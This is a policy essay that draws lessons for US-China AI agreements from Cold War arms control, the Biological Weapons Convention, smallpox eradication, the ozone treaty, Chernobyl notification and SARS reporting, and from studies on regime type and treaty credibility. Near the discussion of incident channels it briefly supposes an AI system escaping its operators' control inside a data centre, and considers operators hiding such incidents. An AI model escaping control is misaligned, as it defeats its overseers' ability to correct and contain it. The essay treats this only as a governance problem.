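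Ding's explanation depends on how complex the technology is. Early locks were simple enough for a general description to be useful. By the 1990s, engineers had built the locks deep into the warhead, so a useful explanation might reveal how the warhead worked. The recipients also needed know-how, which specialists pass on by working together. The two groups of scientists must trust each other to learn how to help without giving away too much. American and Russian laboratories built this trust over years of contact, whereas exchanges with Chinese laboratories were newer and ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of Chinese spying.

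Concern about strengthening a rival is a plausible alternative explanation for why the United States was more willing to help Russia than China with nuclear weapons security. Russia already had advanced warheads, so the United States had less to lose by helping it. Fear of an unauthorised launch does not seem to explain the difference, since a launch by China would also have been a disaster for Americans.

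The United States and China kept cooperating for longer on civilian nuclear safety and the protection of nuclear material. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) remembers China as a latecomer to the nuclear field that was eager to learn. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, rivalry between the two countries has since derailed official engagement, though the centre hosted an unofficial meeting of experts in July 2026. Both governments still have an interest in keeping nuclear material from terrorists, but this was not enough to sustain official cooperation.

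RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the precedent to AI. It suggests that Washington may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest, but that technical help could also advance China's AI. Sharing procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents would be less dangerous. By Ding's reasoning, a list of dangerous capabilities to test for might be like the early locks, which needed only a general description. A method for making a model reliably obey its operators might be more like the later locks, because engineers would have to reveal a good deal about how they trained the model.

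### The INF Treaty and on-site inspection

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union stopped refusing to admit inspectors, a refusal that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan and the comprehensive test ban. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

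Both sides feared these missiles for good reason. Soviet SS-20s could hit any capital in Western Europe, and the American Pershing II, which arrived in West Germany in 1983, could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. Soviet leaders would have had almost no time to check whether a warning was real. Huge crowds protested in Western Europe. Relations were so tense that some Soviet officials worried that a NATO exercise in November 1983 might be cover for an attack.

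But fear did not produce an agreement in 1983. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the American missiles began to arrive. It returned in 1985, and in early 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that any deal on missiles also restrict Reagan's plan for defences in space. Economic strain and a new leader therefore seem to explain the agreement better than fear alone. The American deployment also mattered, because it gave Moscow something to gain from a ban.

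The treaty had far stricter checks than any earlier one. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched the other side destroy them and could visit declared sites at short notice. For 13 years, Americans monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet.

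The Soviet Union was still a one-party state when it accepted these inspections, so its political system alone does not explain why it had earlier refused them. But it was becoming more open under Gorbachev. The United States also had secrets to protect. American negotiators had asked for the right to inspect any suspicious site at any time, but they dropped this demand when Moscow seemed ready to accept it, because the Soviets would have gained the same access to American sites.

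INF Treaty inspectors had an easier task than AI inspectors would have. They could count large objects, and because the ban was complete, any prohibited missile they found after the destruction deadline was evidence of a violation. For AI, governments would have to agree on a limit that inspectors could check almost as simply, perhaps by counting chips or measuring their use.

### The end of the treaties and the talks of November 2026

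Most of these limits are now gone. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences against states such as North Korea and Iran. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a prohibited cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same kind of missile.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, but said Russia would stay within the numerical limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. Kang notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that it was the last nuclear treaty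 between the two countries.

The restraint on testing has also weakened. In October 2025, Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with China and Russia, according to The Week's *Trump ends Asia trip with Xi meeting, nuke threat*. None of the three countries had tested a nuclear weapon since the 1990s.

Nuclear war was no less destructive and remained a shared danger, but other conditions for agreement disappeared. A third power was building up its arsenal, Russia and the United States were supporting opposite sides in a war, and Washington thought it was keeping to limits that others ignored or had never accepted.

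Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, at the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their joint session lasted an hour and a half, including interpretation, according to WGCU's *Trump, Xi and Putin meet as global alliances hang in the balance* (2026). Trump spoke of reducing the number of weapons and the risk of their use. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that Xi said "every effort must be made to prevent nuclear war". He also called for mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention, according to the Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026).

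Kang reports no concrete agreement on arms control. According to a White House statement, all three endorsed the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised dialogues on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on that sentence in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty. The leaders of five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated it in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. Signing it is evidently a poor guide to what a government will do next. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a more specific statement, affirming that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it was not a binding limit either.

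The main obstacle to a three-way treaty is a dispute over fairness. China has more than 600 warheads by the estimate Kang gives, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. China wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts any limit, but the United States wants China included from the start. A freeze at present numbers would keep China behind, much as an early cap on AI might preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead. The Soviet Union accepted limits on its long-range missiles only after it had roughly caught up with the United States. If China takes the same view of AI, it may resist a cap until it has caught up.

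### Whether the rivals gave up anything they needed

A sceptic can read this history as a series of agreements to stop doing things that had lost their value. The hotline did not limit any weapons. By the time of the 1963 test ban, the superpowers had learned a great deal from atmospheric tests and could continue testing underground, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. The ABM Treaty restricted defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew when it wanted better ones. On this reading, the fear of nuclear war led leaders to sign agreements that hardly changed their arsenals.

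The sceptic is largely right about the test ban, though people around the world benefited from less fallout. The sceptic's argument fits the INF Treaty much less well. The treaty eliminated some of the newest missiles on both sides. The Soviet Union had deployed SS-20s throughout the previous decade and gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. Gorbachev even agreed to destroy the SS-23, a new missile that Soviet generals wanted to keep and said had too short a range for the treaty to cover. A sceptic could answer that Gorbachev was under economic pressure, but that only explains why he gave up weapons that were still useful.

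The ABM Treaty is a mixed case. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based defence and claimed that the treaty allowed it. Many senators disagreed, and Congress restricted the tests. The treaty therefore constrained the administration, at least for a time. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty. American satellites found it, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

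The idea of what a state "needs" is also a problem, because it depends on what the state's rival has. The United States had less need for a missile defence system if the Soviet Union had only a small one, and both sides needed fewer missiles if neither had good defences. A limit can therefore make the weapons it forbids less valuable to both sides, as in an assurance game. A sceptic who looks only at what states wanted after signing an agreement may mistake its effect for its cause.

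Countries may find a cap on AI harder to accept than a cap on nuclear warheads. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, extra warheads add little to its security, so it can accept a limit without feeling much weaker. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage. A cap on AI would require governments to give up something they still want, unless they come to believe that such a point exists or that the most capable systems would be too dangerous for their owners to use.

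## Historical cases: disease, biological weapons, ozone and reactor accidents

Epidemics, ozone depletion and reactor accidents can harm people without anyone intending it, and an AI accident would resemble them more than it would a nuclear attack. Between 1958 and 2005, governments with opposed political systems agreed on rules for all three dangers and for biological weapons. The results range from the eradication of smallpox to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, violated from the day it took effect. Four factors help explain the differences: whether the danger also threatened the state it came from, how sure governments were of the danger, what they had to give up, and whether others could detect cheating.

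### Smallpox eradication

In May 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to rid the world of smallpox. The most common form of the disease killed about a third of the people who caught it. The Soviet Union had eliminated it at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year, many of them across the long borders with Iran and Afghanistan. Zhdanov argued that even countries free of smallpox would have to keep paying for vaccination as long as the virus survived anywhere, so one global campaign would be cheaper. He promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year.

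Nobody disputed the danger of smallpox, but the United States did not support the Soviet project against it for seven years. The historian Erez Manela (2010) explains in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that the US government was already paying for a WHO campaign against malaria, without Soviet involvement, and saw no reason to support a rival Soviet project. The WHO set up a smallpox programme in 1959 but gave it only one medical officer in Geneva and four field staff.

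By the mid-1960s the malaria campaign was failing, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT, and American epidemiologists had come to see smallpox as a better target. President Johnson also wanted an inexpensive way to show goodwill while the Vietnam War was damaging his country's reputation. In May 1965 he committed the United States to ending smallpox within ten years. The disease was no more dangerous to Americans in 1965 than it had been in 1958, so fear of it can't explain the change in American policy.

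The smallpox campaign began in earnest in 1967, when the disease was still killing about two million people a year. The Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of vaccine. The programme cost $98 million. The United States paid $25 million of that directly and was the largest donor to the international bodies that paid about a third. An American, Donald Henderson, ran the campaign from Geneva. Moscow had wanted a Russian in the job, but a senior Soviet health official told Henderson that they had checked him out and would support him fully. Laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow shared the analysis of samples, and when Soviet vaccine had quality problems, Henderson raised them in private. The last natural outbreak ended in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO certified eradication in 1980.

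Manela gives several reasons why rivalry did not stop the vaccination campaign. Political leaders approved it and then lost interest, which left it to health officials who cared more about the disease than about the Cold War. Both governments believed that modern science should conquer nature in poor countries. The WHO could also take the credit, which neither superpower would have conceded to the other. Rivalry even helped, because both were competing for influence in those countries. Johnson told the world that the campaign went beyond the Cold War, while officials in his administration defended such health programmes at home as a way to fight communism.

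Smallpox itself also made cooperation easy. It had no animal host, nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, and a good vaccine already existed. Teams could therefore find an outbreak and vaccinate the people around it instead of vaccinating everyone. A few governments hid outbreaks, but the virus kept spreading and searchers eventually found it. Neither superpower gave up a weapon, an industry or a secret by taking part. Experts had chosen smallpox because it was the most promising disease to eradicate, so the campaign's success is weak evidence about harder cases.

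### The Biological Weapons Convention

While Soviet vaccine was ending smallpox in Asia and Africa, Soviet military scientists were preparing the smallpox virus as a weapon. Zhdanov later chaired the council that oversaw the scientific side of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, according to Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who served on it.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. His advisers thought that a country with nuclear weapons did not need germ weapons, and that cheap ones might help weaker states. Britain had proposed a treaty banning them four months earlier. Moscow opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with Washington (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The two governments removed Britain's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification, leaving a ban on developing,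 producing and stockpiling biological weapons. States signed the treaty in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Around the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. It came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some plants were ready to start producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

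Soviet leaders apparently did not see these weapons as a danger to themselves. Leitenberg points out that the delivery systems could not reach the United States beyond Alaska, so the targets would have been in Europe and China. Plague or smallpox released there could have spread back to Soviet territory, but anthrax rarely passes from person to person. Some Soviet institutions also had much to lose by giving up the weapons. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) argues that Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and that scientists decided to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. This precedent counts against the hope that experts will restrain their governments. But the official records of the decision remain classified, so Zilinskas reconstructed its causes largely from interviews, memoirs and reporting.

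In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said in 1980 that it suspected a weapons accident, but it could not send inspectors. The Soviet explanation persuaded some Western scientists, among them the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged Nixon to give up germ weapons. In 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible, Meselson led a team to the city and showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued after the accident, even though it had killed Soviet citizens and revealed the danger to the people in charge.

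The Soviets may also have believed that the United States was cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's decision, a double agent falsely reported that the American programme was continuing in secret. Officials in Washington discovered this and stopped it by mid-1971. In a 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception a horrendous mistake. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that they thought it might have strengthened the Soviets' existing belief that the Americans had never stopped. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their claim that the Soviets seem to have made more anthrax because they thought the United States was doing the same.

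Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. This is compatible with his earlier position, since a false belief could have led Moscow to increase production in a programme it would have kept anyway. But the evidence is thin. The Central Committee papers he obtained do not mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

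Inspections could have shown each side whether the other had an offensive biological weapons programme. The United States had abolished its programme more than five years before it ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, as NTI's *United States Biological Overview* notes, but it had no agreed way to prove this to Moscow. Because the programme had already ended, American compliance is poor evidence that the treaty restrained anyone.

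A Soviet laboratory director defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had accepted inspectors at Soviet missile sites, denied it existed. Politburo documents show he knew about it, although his generals also lied to him. In 1992 Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme and agreed to let foreigners visit military laboratories, but talks on the visits ended without success in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Russia says it has no biological weapons and does no prohibited work, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

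This history is the strongest evidence against the idea that common fear is enough to restrain rivals. The strong claim holds only in the narrow sense that both superpowers accepted a legal duty, because the Soviet Union went on to build up the weapons it had promised to give up. A defender of the claim could reply that Soviet leaders never truly feared germ weapons, which may be right, but they had signed a text calling the use of such weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", and no outsider could tell whether they meant it.

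The United States, like the Soviet Union, wanted to protect its secrets. In 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Convention, arguing that inspectors could expose American defence work and commercial secrets and would still miss a determined cheat. Biological research is hard to inspect because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and a laboratory can destroy its stocks before inspectors arrive.

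### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases found in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Damage to the layer would cause more skin cancer and cataracts in every country, including those that made the gases. The harm would be uneven, because the added skin cancer would mainly affect people with light skin.

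Rich democracies disagreed sharply about what to do about CFCs. American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols. European governments thought the science too speculative to justify the cost. Britain was especially reluctant because it exported CFCs and had one of the world's largest producers, Imperial Chemical Industries. As late as 1985, European leaders accused the Americans of "scare-mongering".

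In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. A large international assessment followed in 1986. The American company DuPont, the biggest CFC producer, had spent the 1970s attacking the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, but it now supported international limits. It had made progress on substitutes, and a treaty would create a market for them. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, a compromise between an American proposal for a 95% cut and a European one for a freeze. They acted on strong evidence but without certainty, since scientists did not confirm until the following year that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

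India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90% of its CFCs. The Montreal Protocol allowed developing countries to increase their CFC use for ten years before cutting it. India and China joined only in the early 1990s, after rich countries had agreed to pay into a fund to help developing countries replace CFCs. Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty gave them another reason to join, and made it harder for producers to escape the limits by moving abroad.

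Climate change is also a common danger, but the United States responded to it very differently. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compares the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases for richer countries and none for China or India. The American estimates he relies on are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto:

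| What the United States would gain or lose | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, with all parties | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal limits, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol, with all parties | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto limits, United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these figures, the United States gained by protecting the ozone layer even if no other country did, so ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement was still useful, because the official American projection was that ozone loss by 2100 would be 50% without controls, 49% if the United States acted alone and 1.2% under the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, offered Americans little. One influential estimate was that it would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because it left out developing countries. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously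 under a Republican president not known for environmental concern. In 1997, under a Democratic president, it voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty like Kyoto.

The individual figures are very uncertain. The estimated benefits of the ozone treaty depend on a forecast that it would prevent about five million skin cancer deaths among Americans by 2165. Sunstein also gives a rough worldwide estimate of only 333,500 by 2060. Daniel Magraw, in a response summarised with the 2008 version of Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, objects that the comparison plays down how different the two problems are and that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable method. Sunstein had already answered part of this by claiming only that American officials saw the costs and benefits roughly this way. Even if the gain from the ozone treaty were a tenth of the estimate, it would far exceed the cost.

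Sunstein also expected most members of the European Union to miss their Kyoto targets, but the 15 older members together cut emissions by more than they had promised, helped by the recession after 2008. Kyoto shows that some states will keep a costly promise even when they would face little punishment for breaking it. But it did little to reduce the danger, because the largest emitters had made no binding promise.

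Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been much better. By the time Sunstein wrote, global emissions of the chemicals it covers had fallen by more than 95%. Atmospheric measurements can also expose cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government first said that the problem was smaller than the measurements implied, then cracked down, and emissions soon fell. No foreign inspector had to enter a Chinese factory. Detection took years, but the delay was tolerable because the ozone layer changes slowly.

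### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. Soviet officials evacuated the nearest town the next afternoon but did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, a detector at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away found radioactive particles on a worker's shoes. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow what had happened, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences. People in Kyiv marched in the May Day parade three days later. Gorbachev did not speak to the country about the accident until 14 May, when he also proposed an international early-warning system.

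Governments adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect on 27 October that year. If an accident releases radioactive material that could matter for safety in another country, the responsible state must "forthwith" notify the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the size and likely path of the release, the weather and its own protective measures. Every party must keep a contact point open around the clock. OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including several international organisations.

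Fear clearly mattered, since the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on such warnings in 1985 and governments made the warnings a legal duty only after the accident. The guidelines also gave the drafters a starting point. But states agreed on the Convention quickly mainly because it requires so little. No state had to close a reactor, change its design or admit an inspector. The state where the accident happened decides whether it is serious enough to report. The text sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to report, and a party can opt out of its rules on courts and arbitration. The duty covers reactors of every kind, including military ones, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

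A large radioactive release is hard to hide, so a government that conceals one gains only a few days, but it can gain more by concealing a small one. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals and suspected the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia may have had no duty to report the release even if it came from Mayak.

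### SARS and the health regulations

In November 2002 people in Guangdong province in southern China began to fall ill with a new kind of pneumonia, which doctors later named severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Under Chinese rules, news of such outbreaks was a state secret until the health ministry announced it. China first reported the disease to the WHO on 11 February 2003. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

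In early April the Chinese health minister said the outbreak was under control and that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a senior military surgeon, told journalists that one army hospital alone had 60. On 20 April the leadership dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's count of confirmed cases from 37 to 339. By the time the epidemic ended in July, more than 8,000 people had caught SARS and 774 had died, most of them in mainland China and Hong Kong.

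China therefore suffered most from its own delay. But an official who reported bad news early could have lost his job, and one who kept quiet might hope that the outbreak would fade before investors and superiors noticed. A government can have an interest in disclosure that its officials do not share. One case cannot show whether one-party states conceal more than democracies do; that requires statistical studies.

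China had not broken an international reporting rule, because the old health regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The WHO had been trying to revise them since 1995, and after SARS its members finished the revision within two years. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a government has 48 hours to assess a worrying event and then 24 hours to report it if it could be an international emergency, whatever the disease. The WHO can also act on reports from journalists, doctors or other countries by asking the government concerned to confirm them. If that government refuses to cooperate, the WHO can share what it knows with other states. It cannot enter a country without permission or punish one that fails to report.

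The regulations have worked unevenly. Mexico and the United States promptly reported a new influenza virus in April 2009. In December 2019, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a local government website and an outside alert network. China answered the WHO's questions on 3 January 2020. Meanwhile, police in Wuhan had reprimanded a doctor for warning his colleagues, and Chinese authorities did not confirm until 20 January that the new coronavirus was spreading between people. The world heard about Covid-19 within weeks of the first known cases, compared with about three months for SARS, but still too late to contain it.

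Reporting an outbreak quickly can harm the state that reports it. When South Africa and Botswana reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of governments restricted flights from southern Africa within days, against the WHO's advice. Governments that saw this have less reason to report the next outbreak quickly. WHO members revised the International Health Regulations again in 2024, but the United States rejected the changes in 2025, objecting that they would give the organisation too much influence over American policy.

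### What AI has in common with each case

| Case | Did the danger threaten the state it came from? | How certain was it? | What did restraint cost? | Could others see cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes, though poor countries suffered most | Certain | Little, and no military power | Mostly, because outbreaks were visible |
| Biological weapons | Partly, and Soviet leaders apparently discounted it | Military effects uncertain | Little for the United States, much for Soviet military science | Hardly at all |
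| Ozone | Yes | Well supported by 1987, confirmed in 1988 | Little once substitutes were in sight | Yes, but it took years |
| Reactor accidents | Yes | Certain after April 1986 | Only prompt disclosure | Yes, if the release was large |
| SARS | Yes | Unclear at first | Disclosure could hurt trade and careers | Usually only after the disease had spread |

Of these cases, biological weapons are the most similar to AI. In both fields, the same research can serve medicine, business and war, some of the military value depends on secrecy, and scientists gain money and prestige when leaders fear falling behind. A government that signed a ban could continue in secret and believe that its rival was doing the same. AI is easier to inspect because training the largest models takes many chips and a lot of electricity, while a biological weapons laboratory can look like any other laboratory. But AI is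 harder to restrict because leading companies already earn large sums from it, whereas countries were not making money from biological weapons such as anthrax.

Like smallpox, some AI dangers come from outside the rival governments. Criminals who use AI to attack hospitals threaten both China and the United States, and the two could work together against them without giving up anything they want, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with smallpox vaccine. Limiting their own most capable AI systems would require both to give up something they want.

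The ozone agreement depended on substitutes for the chemicals it restricted, and there is no safe substitute for a lead in AI. But there may be a substitute for publishing the weights of a model with dangerous biological knowledge. The company could sell access through its own servers, where it can block misuse, so under a rule against publishing such weights it would lose only some of its business. Trade measures could also work, because few firms make advanced chips. However, the risks from AI are far less certain than those from ozone depletion were in 1987, and an undetected violation might do its damage in months.

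The Chernobyl Convention has a similar purpose to the AI incident channel that the United States and China promised each other in September 2026. Both call for governments to share information without restricting the dangerous activity itself, which helps explain why governments could agree on them. But foreign instruments would detect a reactor accident on Chernobyl's scale even if nobody reported it. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and they stopped it before it left the data centre, nothing would cross the border for the other country to detect, even though that country might badly need the warning.

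An incident of that sort would be more like the first weeks of SARS, when the signs were ambiguous and the people who saw them had reasons to stay quiet. An AI company might fear its regulators, its investors or a rival's engineers, and its government might fear sanctions on its AI industry. Unlike the nuclear convention, the health regulations let the WHO act on information from sources other than the government concerned. A similar rule for AI would allow action on a warning from an employee or an outside researcher, provided the two governments could agree on who should receive it.

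## Statistical studies: whether the type of government affects treaties

The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons and was slow to admit the Chernobyl accident, and Chinese officials played down SARS. A few famous cases are not enough to tell whether the political system was to blame, or whether one-party states make poor treaty partners, so political scientists have compared large numbers of agreements and disputes. Their results suggest that a state's political system affects which agreements it signs and how far other states believe it. The results do not show that a democracy and a one-party state are unable to keep to a limit on arms.

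### Why the political system might matter

Other governments have more reason to believe a leader's promise if breaking it would hurt the leader at home. Political scientists call this harm an audience cost. Democratic leaders seem to face it most directly, because voters can remove them. Courts and legislatures can also hold a leader to a treaty once it has become domestic law. *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, a study of Japan and the United States, argues that domestic constraints can keep leaders faithful to trade and alliance commitments even when nothing abroad compels them. These constraints also affect how easily other countries can monitor a government's behaviour.

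Democratic institutions can also make treaties harder to ratify and keep. A legislature with the power to bind a president can also refuse to ratify a treaty, and elections can bring in leaders who didn't sign it and choose to leave, as American withdrawals from arms treaties show. A one-party leadership has neither problem, so it can keep to an unpopular agreement for decades if it continues to support it.

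Changes of leader can also support cooperation. If other states refuse to deal with a leader who cheated but start afresh with the successor, voters have a reason to remove the cheating leader. This works less well in an autocracy, where trying to remove the leader can be dangerous.

Strong institutions at home do not necessarily help states cooperate abroad. Using a theoretical model in *Do Credible Domestic Institutions Promote Credible International Agreements?*, Conconi and Perroni find that governments unable to bind themselves at home may cooperate more easily with each other, especially when their policies have large effects across borders. This is probably because such governments do worse on their own, so they have more to lose if cooperation collapses.

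### Like and unlike pairs

Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, argues that democratic leaders can commit themselves credibly but suffer at home when a policy fails, while autocratic leaders are less able to commit themselves but can survive a failure more easily. Two democracies can therefore rely on each other's promises, and two autocracies can each withstand a broken promise, but in a mixed pair the democratic leader needs an assurance that the autocratic leader cannot easily give. Consistent with this, mixed pairs of states cooperated less from 1953 to 1978 than pairs of democracies or pairs of autocracies.

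The United States and China are a mixed pair, so this finding is discouraging. But it comes from the Cold War, when many democracies and communist states belonged to hostile alliances. Statistical controls may not fully separate the effect of having different political systems from that of being in opposing alliances.

*Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2002) found that after the Second World War, democracies were about twice as likely as autocracies to form a preferential trade agreement, and pairs of democracies were roughly four times as likely as pairs of autocracies. These figures suggest that mixed pairs fall in between, whereas they ranked lowest in Leeds's study.

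Their explanation is that voters cannot easily tell whether hard times come from the world economy or from favours to protected industries. A trade partner will complain if the government breaks a trade agreement, so a leader can reassure voters by signing one. An AI treaty could similarly reassure voters who cannot judge how careful a developer is, but only if the treaty partner could see what the developer was doing.

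The advantage of democracies may also depend on what their politicians want. Mansfield and colleagues argued that two democracies agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and a non-democracy do, but Dai (2002), in *Political Regimes and International Trade*, found that this depends on the decision-makers' preferences. Democracies also differ in how well they comply. Among democratic members of the world trade system between 1980 and 2003, countries with majoritarian elections or single-member districts, which the United States uses for its House of Representatives, were more likely to break the rules than those with proportional representation.

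### Autocratic leaders who can lose their jobs

Leaders of one-party states sometimes face an audience too, although a small one. In 1964 senior Soviet officials removed Khrushchev from power, and nearly all of them kept their own positions. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that an autocratic leader can make credible threats if senior figures can organise against the leader, they disapprove of backing down, and foreigners can see that they might act.

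Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. If the target of a threat believed it, the target should have been less likely to respond with military action of its own. Allowing for military power, geography, alliances and the issue in dispute, she estimated how often targets would respond:

| Government making the threat | Estimated chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27% |
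| Single-party state | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

In a personalist regime, the leader personally controls the security services and access to high office, so few insiders can organise against him. Targets were more likely to resist personalist regimes, new democracies and unstable autocracies than they were to resist stable democracies, and these differences were statistically significant. Single-party states and military regimes did not differ significantly from stable democracies.

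These results count against treating all autocracies as unreliable, but which row describes China today is uncertain. Xi Jinping ended the presidential term limit in 2018 and has since purged generals he had promoted. If foreign governments conclude that nobody in the Party could punish him, then by Weeks's reasoning they should trust his word less than that of leaders who ruled more collectively.

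Earlier evidence of a democratic advantage also has a selection problem. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) point out that democracies rarely have territorial disputes, which are especially likely to lead to war. Democratic leaders can therefore choose more carefully which crises to enter. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, which estimates audience costs country by country, identifies a free press as one influence on them besides regime type.

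Threats also differ from promises of restraint. Everyone sees when a leader backs down from a public threat, but a government might break a limit on AI in secret. Even if the violation became known, voters or senior Party members who mainly feared losing the AI race might approve of it. Audience costs can support an AI agreement only if the people able to punish the leader want the limit kept. It is not enough for the leader and a few scientific advisers to fear the danger.

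### Information control and disclosure

Statistical studies of official data give some support to the idea that autocracies conceal more. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2011) found that democracies report more economic data to international bodies. Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of how bright countries are at night. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that real growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

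How a government reports economic statistics is only an indirect guide to how it would report an AI accident. Leaders publish growth figures partly to take credit for the growth, while an accident may be embarrassing in any political system.

Democracies and one-party states may differ mainly in what happens after officials or companies decide to keep quiet. Courts, legislators and the press in a democracy can still expose what a one-party state could suppress, so foreign governments would have more reason to want independent evidence from China than from the United States. China could object that a rule requiring more evidence from it assumed bad faith.

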